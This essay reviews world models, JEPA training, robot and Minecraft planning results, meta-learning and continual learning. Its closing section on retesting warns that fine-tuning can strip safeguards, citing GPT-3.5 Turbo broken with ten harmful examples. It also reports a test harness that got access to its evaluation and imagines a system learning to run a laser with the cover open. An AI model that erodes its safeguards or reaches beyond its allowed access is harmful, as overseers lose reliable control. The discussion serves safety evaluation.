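LeCun's preferred form of self-supervised learning is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. Training works like this:

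1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels in two frames, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, which are their representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the representations of the missing blocks.
4. Another copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the target representations.
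5. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the total absolute difference between the predicted and target lists for the missing blocks.

The encoder can reduce the loss to zero by giving every block the same list, a failure researchers call collapse. Suppose a ball moves one centimetre to the right per frame. A useful encoder represents each frame by the ball's position, so the predictor only has to add one, but it will still make small errors because real measurements are noisy. An encoder that outputs 7 for every frame makes prediction perfect, but its output contains no information about the ball.

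Assran and colleagues prevent collapse in two ways. Training changes the first encoder to improve the predictions, but it cannot directly change the second encoder to make the targets easier. Each of the second encoder's weights is a running average of the first encoder's past weights, so the second encoder follows the first slowly. This works in practice, but nobody fully understands why.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a simpler method with a clearer justification. Their loss has two parts:

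loss = prediction error + λ · penalty

The penalty is small when the representations form a round cloud with a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. To check this, the software projects the cloud onto 1,024 random lines and tests how closely each projection matches a bell curve. If the encoder collapses, every projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. The penalty's weight, λ, is the only setting in the loss that still needs tuning. The closest earlier method had six, so LeWorldModel would do better on Kriuk's count of settings that people choose by hand.

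### Why not predict pixels?

If a leaf in a video could blow to either of two places with equal probability, a network trained to minimize squared error in pixel brightness will predict a blend of leaf and background in both. A JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels, which "are not state", as Goldfeder and colleagues put it. Its representation can leave out the leaf's exact position and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball.

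This argument is weaker against language models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can treat two continuations as equally likely without blurring them together. Modern video generators also avoid blur by producing one sharp possibility at a time, though they still use computation on details such as leaves.

Leaving out details also risks losing important information. An encoder that learns to ignore whatever it can't predict might discard a faint, rare peak in a spectrum, which could be what a chemist is looking for. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that their model can use only the information in its representations.

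*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for predicting representations. The hypothesis is that as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they are trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this happens for JEPAs if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene, such as two descriptions of one street.

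They also show that next-token prediction is a kind of JEPA with poor training pairs, because both parts of each pair come from the same document. In their experiments, training on good pairs took 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with image models. A text JEPA with 109 million weights agreed with image models more closely than any language model they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion weights. A follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), extends the comparison to a language model with 284 billion weights and gets the same result.

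A 42-fold saving in data is what supporters of SAI should hope for, but this saving was in making text and image representations agree, which is different from learning to do a task. In the follow-up's practical tests, on simulations and on recordings of brain activity during sleep, its method beat open vision-language models, even though those models had trained on matched pairs and it had not. The theorem also makes the contrast with language models less sharp, because it treats next-token prediction as a poor version of the same method.

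### Choosing actions by simulation

Assran and colleagues then turned their video model into V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for a robot arm. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and a record of how the arm moved. The predictor takes the current representation and a proposed movement, and predicts the next representation.

To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a sequence of actions a is

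cost(a) = | predicted representation after a − representation of the goal photograph |

The system simulates many sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost. Suppose, for simplicity, that the representation is just the gripper's position, the gripper is at 0 cm, and the goal is at 10 cm.

| Candidate sequence | Predicted position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right 5, then right 2 | 7 cm | 3 |
| Right 5, then right 6 | 11 cm | 1 |
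| Left 3, then right 4 | 1 cm | 9 |

The second sequence has the lowest cost. The system can then generate new candidates close to the best ones and compare again, which might produce "right 5, then right 5" with a cost of 0. The robot carries out only the first move, then takes another picture. If the arm slipped and moved 4 cm instead of 5, the next plan starts from 4 cm.

No part of this procedure is specific to one task. The same world model can be used for a different goal by supplying a different photograph, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues associate world models with learning from few examples or none.

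### Results with robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that turns images directly into movements. Octo had trained on more than a million recorded robot movements and then on the full dataset that supplied V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of training data. Each figure is an average over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

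| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup to a point | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box to a point | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The world model did much better on most tasks that involved handling objects, but the numbers are rough. V-JEPA 2-AC placed boxes more often than it grasped them, even though a robot has to grasp a box before placing it. One likely reason is that people gave it extra photographs for the placing tasks, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination.

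In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and simulated ten times as many candidates. At those speeds, planning a placing task with 18 actions takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. These results support predicting representations rather than generating video, but this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and specialists in Cosmos might have got better results.

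These results show how useful a prior from video can be. They don't measure how fast the system learns, because it learned nothing in the new laboratories. The arms were also the same model as in the training videos, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Kriuk would count the camera position as a setting that a person chose.

### Results in Minecraft

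World models can also replace practice. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside that model by trial and error, with rewards for completing subtasks such as making a tool. When it plays, it relies on what it learned in practice instead of comparing candidate action sequences, as V-JEPA 2-AC does.

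In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model that combines vision and language, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after training on the same recordings. An earlier OpenAI agent, trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got past making sticks.

Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is a poor success rate, and the system relied on a list of subtasks written by people. More important, the world model learned most of what it needed from video alone. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of actions, it got 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the actions. In another test, it had actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape,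 but it still got at least about three-quarters of the benefit in two other regions that look very different.

This is good evidence for the second step of the argument but less clear evidence for the fourth. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Dreamer 4 as an example of predicting representations, and it does predict compressed representations, but it learned them by reconstructing pixels. Its success therefore doesn't show that pixels are bad to learn from.

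### Smaller models and distant goals

LeWorldModel, which LeCun helped develop, has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. In tests by Maes and colleagues on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position, it had an 18% higher success rate than the closest earlier method, and it planned up to 48 times as fast as a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. A laboratory could plausibly train such a model on data from its own instrument.

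Distant goals remain a problem. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel as a hobby project and trained it on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps well and could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. But when the goal was further away, it could not reliably get him over the first large obstacle.

One amateur experiment is weak evidence, but its result matches a limit that Assran and colleagues report. The number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length. With five possible moves per step, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and about 95 trillion 20-step sequences. This growth is why V-JEPA 2-AC needed intermediate photographs to place a cup. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest hierarchy as part of the solution, with one component setting intermediate goals and another working out how to reach them.

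### LeCun's company

LeCun has a commercial interest in world models. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop them. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. It also reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 showed that current models are brittle.

The author line of the SAI paper lists LeCun under New York University and does not mention AMI Labs. The company is relevant because the third and fourth steps of the argument recommend the kind of system it is building. LeCun held these views before he had a company to fund. In February 2025, while he still worked at Meta, he called for systems that "learn world models from sensory input" in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him still arguing that language models handle sequences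 of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence.

AMI Labs has not yet shown what its approach can do commercially. Its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun is also a co-author of V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and the paper on text and image representations. Dreamer 4 is the main evidence here from a group that does not include him.

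### Do errors grow exponentially?

Goldfeder and colleagues write that the errors of autoregressive models "diverge exponentially with prediction length". They cite a 2024 lecture in which LeCun gave the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
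| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

It matters a lot whether errors are independent. Suppose a model misunderstands one task in ten and has a 10% chance of an error at each step of that task, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of tasks, whether they take 100 steps or 1,000. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to work out a game or to fail completely, which looks more like this example than like the formula.

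Correcting errors also matters. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but detects and repairs 95% of its errors, the chance of a lasting error is 0.05% per step. Its success rate over 1,000 steps is then 61% instead of 0.004%. An agent that writes software can run the program, read the error message and try again. An agent that runs a spectrometer can measure a known sample to check its settings.

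The research organization METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that the best model finished about half of the tasks that take people roughly an hour. If errors came at a constant rate, that model would finish only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. But METR found that the length of tasks models could finish with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which in the formula means the rate of lasting errors halved over each of those periods.

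Models have improved a lot since then. In Anthropic's protein experiment, Claude worked on a single target for up to 24 hours without help on any design decision, though METR does not count hours of machine time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is even stronger evidence, since one uncorrected mistake can ruin a proof. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. If a solution took 10,000 tokens, the formula would imply about one error in 500,000 tokens. Astra probably makes many more mistakes than that and fixes them.

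The formula also applies to world models. V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and Dreamer 4 are autoregressive because they predict the future step by step from their own earlier predictions. World Labs also describes the world model it introduces in *Atlas* (2026) as autoregressive. Assran et al. and Maes et al. both list accumulating errors as a limit of their systems, and both deal with it by carrying out part of a plan, looking at the result and planning again. Language-model agents use the same remedy when they test their code. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to give any system frequent feedback, rather than a reason to prefer one approach to the other.

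### The rules that Astra wrote

Language models can also build world models in writing. ARC Prize studied how GPT-6 Astra reached its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, "retract10 to2" was a step in a plan for moving coloured parts. In another note, Astra recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing.

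In a separate test where Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For the maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

These programs are world models in the ordinary sense, because they predict how a situation will change and Astra used them to plan. Earlier language models failed at this. When ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, it called one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model".

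The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took Astra's notes as support for his years-long argument for what he calls neurosymbolic systems. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus explains that neural networks in such a system recognize patterns, while classical AI techniques help with planning and reasoning. In a post quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models.

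The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why written rules help. The player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, without ever placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Three rings take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Marcus describes a Tufts University study in which robot models built on language models could solve small versions but failed as the researchers added rings. A player with a 1% chance of error on each move would succeed 93% of the time with three rings and 0.003% of the time with ten. But a correct program for the puzzle needs only a few lines, and a computer can use it to carry out all 1,023 moves correctly. A model that writes the program has a few dozen chances to make an error instead of about a thousand.

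Marcus is right that Astra's success supports symbolic world models, but it is less clear that it supports his criticism of language models. Nine months earlier, he had said that they would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). In one of the tests, Astra wrote its own symbolic planner after engineers gave it a place to run code. In the official tests, it could not run code but still kept track of the games in its notes.

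The result supports part of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, because Astra did well by predicting the results of its moves and planning with those predictions, as the third step recommends. But it weakens another part, because Astra comes from the line of language models that they consider a poor basis for long tasks. Astra also represented the games in symbols, whereas LeCun had expected the best world models to come from video and other sensory data.

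The games suit this method unusually well because a page of rules can describe each one completely. Rules can also partly describe a spectrometer. A model could write down how the slit's width changes the brightness of a reading, then correct the rule after a few measurements. But nobody can write down how a shirt will crumple when a robot picks it up by one sleeve, so a world model learned from video should have the advantage there.

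## Learning new tasks after training

GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 with the help of its notes, without any change to its weights. Chollet used to deny that this counted as learning. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* quotes his view that language models are "basically frozen at inference time" and are "not actually learning anything". The SAI metric does count it, because it measures how quickly a system gets better at a new task, wherever the system stores the improvement.

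### Where a system can keep what it learns

Suppose an AI system using a new spectrometer finds that every reading is 2 units too high. It can keep this finding in its current input. It can also save a note, or a short script that subtracts 2, in a file for later sessions. Or its developers can train its weights on corrected readings until it gives the right values without a reminder.

If the manual and the log come to 40,000 tokens and the model costs $2 per million input tokens, each reading costs an extra 8 cents. A 500-token note costs a tenth of a cent. If training the weights costs $50, it breaks even with using the full input after 625 readings and with using the note after 50,000.

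| | Current input | Notes and code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to store a finding | None | Seconds | Minutes to days |
| Capacity | One window of text | Almost unlimited, but a note helps only if the system finds it again | Large, but new material can damage old skills |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends or the window fills | Until someone deletes the file | Until later training overwrites it |
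| Cost in the example | 8 cents per reading | 0.1 cents per reading | $50 once |

A note is clearly the best way to handle a fixed error of 2 units. Updating the weights is better for skills that nobody can put into words, such as telling a failing lamp from a dirty sample by the look of the spectrum.

### Meta-learning

Developers can also prepare a system in advance to learn quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* mentions this field only briefly, citing a 2017 paper by Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine. Their method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting weights from which a system can learn any task in a family in one or a few training steps. It alternates between two kinds of step:

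inner step, for each task i: θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

outer step: θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here θ is the starting weights, Lᵢ is the loss on task i, and α and β set the size of the steps. The gradient ∇ is the slope of the loss as θ changes, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The inner step trains briefly on one task. The outer step changes the starting weights to reduce the losses that remain after the inner steps, usually measured on fresh examples from each task.

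Suppose the system has a single weight, θ, which it subtracts from every reading. Instrument A needs a correction of 2 and instrument B needs 6, so the losses are (θ − 2)² and (θ − 6)². The inner step size α is 0.25, the outer step size β is 0.5, and θ starts at 0. The inner step moves θ to 1 for A and to 3 for B, which leaves losses of 1 and 9. The slope of their sum with respect to the starting point is −4, so the outer step moves the starting point from 0 to 2. Later rounds move it to 3, then 3.5, and on toward 4. From 4, one inner step leaves a loss of 1 on each instrument.

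Ordinary training on both instruments would also end at 4. The two methods give different answers when one task is easier to learn. Suppose A's loss is 2(θ − 2)², which is twice as steep. One inner step now takes θ to exactly 2 from any starting point, so the starting point no longer affects the result on A, and MAML can start at 6, where B needs no learning.

| Starting point | Total loss before learning | Total loss after one step |
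|---|---|---|
| 3.33, from ordinary training | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| 6, from MAML | 32 | 0 |

MAML starts out three times as bad as ordinary training but is perfect one step later. Here, it would do better than ordinary training on a test of learning speed but worse on a test of breadth.

The method prepares a system only for tasks similar to those it trained on. If a third instrument with the same kind of loss as B needed a correction of 40, one step from 6 would reach only 23. The outer step also takes a lot of computation for large networks, because it calculates how each inner step would change if the starting weights changed.

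### In-context learning and test-time training

Language models acquired a similar ability, called in-context learning, without anyone designing the two steps. Each document in their training data has its own subject, style and facts, so a model predicts the next token better if it learns these from the earlier part of the document. Pretraining therefore roughly corresponds to MAML's outer step, and reading the input corresponds to the inner step, except that no weights change. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could do many tasks given just a few examples in its input.

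Test-time training brings back the inner step by training the system briefly on the new task's examples before it answers. An ARC puzzle may come with only three example pairs, but a program can rotate and recolour them to make many more. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does test-time training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the puzzles as pictures. Its network scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 despite training only on ARC data.

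A hobby project shows that learning new tasks can be cheap, but that it depends heavily on having other tasks to learn from. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde trained a small network from scratch on all the puzzles' examples together, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%. A laboratory with a single new instrument and no pretrained model would also have no other tasks to learn from.

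Systems like these usually discard the changed weights after the task. That is fine for a one-off puzzle, but a laboratory would want to keep what the system learned about its spectrometer.

### Why networks forget

If developers train the one-weight system on instrument A, θ ends at 2. If they then train it on B, θ moves to 6, and every reading from A is now off by 4. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old skills when a network learns something new. One weight can't fit both instruments, but a large network usually has enough weights to do so. Even then, training on B alone does nothing to preserve the network's accuracy on A.

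One remedy is a penalty for moving away from the old value. The system then minimizes

(θ − 6)² + λ(θ − 2)²

With λ = 0 the answer is 6, with λ = 1 it is 4, and with λ = 3 it is 3. A penalty that protects A better also makes the system learn less about B. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known 2017 method, eases this conflict by giving each weight its own penalty, so that weights that mattered little for old tasks can change freely.

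Continual learning is the study of how to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. (ARC Prize uses the term more loosely, for carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next.) *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main remedies for forgetting. Besides penalties, developers can replay old examples during new training, restrict updates to directions that disturb old tasks less, or give each task its own part of the network.

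Replay works well when developers still have the old data. In one study in the survey, models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new text and still performed almost as well on the old text, because the researchers mixed in a small share of old text and adjusted the size of the training steps. But a company that adapts someone else's model rarely has the original data. In another study, which covered models from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, larger models forgot more during later training.

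The survey also reports that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when they copy answers written by others. This is still disputed. A July 2026 paper is titled *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, and other recent work reports severe forgetting when reinforcement learning continues over a long series of tasks.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

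Even remembering isolated facts is hard, though it should be easier than remembering skills. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After teaching the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen, including some that required using a fact, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

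| Training for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement in two formats | 1% |
| Copying answers prepared by a copy of the model that could see the fact | 13% |
| The same, but with the copy guiding answers the model wrote itself | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences | 46% |

The best method still lost more than half. Adding a penalty to keep successive updates from interfering with one another made no clear difference.

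Whether a model remembered a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. They taught the model one fact and then ten more. When they taught the ten later facts as repeated statements, accuracy on the first was 8% or 9%, however they had taught the first. When they used varied examples for the later facts, accuracy on the first was 44% to 48%. Careless later training can therefore ruin even a skill that was taught thoroughly.

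The model also forgot less than its answers suggested. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. Among the facts taught by repetition, those on which the model later failed every question kept a median of 69% of their original increase in probability at the end.

A different approach lets the model edit itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that analyzed its own failures on mathematics problems. It found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from ones that ran out of space, and it edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The model seems to have fixed a bad habit rather than learned new mathematics, but no engineer had to diagnose the problem.

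### Notes compared with weights

Keeping new information outside the model avoids this kind of forgetting because the model itself doesn't change. *DYNA* (2026) stores facts in an external database for this reason, though external storage can fail in other ways.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures learning through notes and learning through weights on the same scale. A system gets 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the system can't reuse an old answer. It gets one penalty point for each wrong answer and one for each example it asks to see. A puzzle it never solves counts as 16 points. Afterwards the researchers freeze the system and test it on new grids for the same 25 rules, and on 100 puzzles with rules it hasn't seen. They report how many fewer penalty points it gets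 than a version that kept nothing.

Most of the tests used two open models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, the examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, one program per rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, retrained weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM, notes with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |

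Only the retrained weights clearly helped with new rules (the 3% and 7% are within the margin of error). A program that solves one puzzle doesn't help with another, but training seems to have made Qwen better at this kind of puzzle in general.

Qwen learned by copying GLM, which complicates the comparison. Qwen played, GLM supplied the replies it would have given in the same situations, and training adjusted a LoRA adapter to match them. The best available system would have no such teacher. But having GLM as a teacher doesn't by itself explain the difference. When GLM wrote Qwen's notes instead, with expert instructions for both models, Qwen saved 34% on familiar rules and had no measurable savings on new ones.

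Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles too.

The notes often failed for mundane reasons. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time and selected them before receiving the next puzzle. GLM saw the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle type returned. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to mark a note as "global" to keep it for later sessions, but never did. When the researchers told Luna to write, check and save a program for each rule, its savings on familiar rules were 62% to 72% in three different harnesses. Better software could therefore fix much of the memory problem, but none of these instructions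 measurably helped with new rules.

Notes can also get worse over time. Lenton and colleagues cite a study of similar puzzles in which a model's memory helped at first but deteriorated as the model kept rewriting it.

### Learning games from files

The ARC Prize entry that Frieder described in December 2026 is a good example of how much a system can learn without changing its weights. Its game agents learned only through their context window and their own files, which listed confirmed rules, failed guesses, and reusable scripts. When an agent's context window filled up, the agent could continue from its files in a new one.

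The system did not train any weights on the test games, and unlike the winner of the 2025 preview contest, it had no separate network trained to explore. Its score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard shows that a system can learn these games well without training weights during the test.

Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2 worked in a similar way. Independent agents wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them in separate workspaces, and another agent inspected the results and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22 on that public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors.

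Training before the test did matter. Frieder recorded agents at work and used the recordings for further training, including reinforcement learning. Six hours into its nine-hour run, one of the selected game entries switched to weights from that training. The weights held general skill at playing and investigating, and the files held the rules of particular games. This seems sensible, because a game's rules are easy to write down but don't help in the next game.

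### Does the learning have to last?

In the contest, a file that helps with only one game counts as much as a lesson that helps with all of them, and SAI's metric doesn't reward lasting lessons either.

Judging a system only by how fast it learns is reasonable for a single job. Suppose one system learns to use a spectrometer in an hour but forgets overnight, while another takes five hours and remembers. A laboratory that needs the instrument for three days spends less time on learning if it uses the first system. After five days the two are equal, and after a year of daily use the first has spent 365 hours learning and the second only five.

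Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that specialists solve this problem. If a copy of the system learns only one instrument, it has nothing else to forget, and the original stays intact. A laboratory could store a small adapter for each instrument and load whichever it needs. But separate copies don't benefit from one another's lessons. In the Continual-ARC tests, training one shared adapter on the puzzles of two users instead of one raised Qwen's savings on new rules from 29% to 40%. (Four users gave 39%, so the benefit levelled off quickly.)

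The definition of SAI doesn't require a system to retain what it learns, but a system that retains general lessons from earlier tasks should learn later ones faster. A test with only a few unrelated tasks would miss this speedup. Testers could also report how long a system takes to relearn a task after a gap.

### Safety tests go out of date

A safety test before release shows how a system behaves before it has learned anything from use. Suppose that in March a developer finds that its AI system for operating a spectrometer always refuses to run the laser with the safety cover open. By June the system has learned from 200 sessions with chemists in a hurry. The March result still holds only if none of that learning affected the refusals. This becomes a concern sooner for systems that learn faster.

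There is good evidence that training on new tasks can weaken safe behaviour. Hou and colleagues describe tests on the TRACE benchmark in which training a language model on a series of new tasks damaged its safety training as well as its general ability. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat.

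Some of this damage may be easy to repair. Hou and colleagues cite work showing that part of what looks like forgetting is a recoverable loss of the old behaviour, and that freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents it. The same point has a less comforting side. O'Neill and colleagues' model kept traces of facts it could no longer use, so a model that developers have trained to stop giving dangerous information may still contain it, and later learning might bring it back. (Their experiment used harmless facts and did not test this.)

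Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because notes change what the model reads. If the system saves the note "leave the cover open, it saves time", the advice will reach every later session that opens the file. But people can check notes by reading them, which they can't do with an adapter. GLM left about a hundred notes and files after 200 puzzles, which one person could read in an afternoon.

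Lenton and colleagues also warn that a system that learns from many users could reveal one user's information to another, which their benchmark doesn't measure. In an early run, one of the harnesses they were testing got access to the evaluation, so they now confine each harness and advise others to do the same. They consider it essential that learning in use doesn't make the service worse for its users, and suggest limiting how far each update can change the model.

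Rules for retesting a model have mostly been tied to changes its developer makes. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Such a schedule suits a product that changes when its developer releases a new version, but it is a poor fit for a thousand copies that each learn something different from their own customers.

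Developers could adapt the method of Continual-ARC for this purpose. Before release, they could put the system through 200 simulated jobs, some with impatient or malicious users. They could then freeze it and compare its answers to safety questions with those of a copy that had learned nothing from the jobs. This would show how the system tends to change, but it would not predict what the system will learn from a particular customer.

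A system that keeps learning after training has to be tested again while it is in use. A short test after each weight update would catch common failures. If an update makes the system fail on 1% of safety questions, a test with 300 questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. Developers should also keep the weights from before each update, so they can restore them when a rare failure turns up later.
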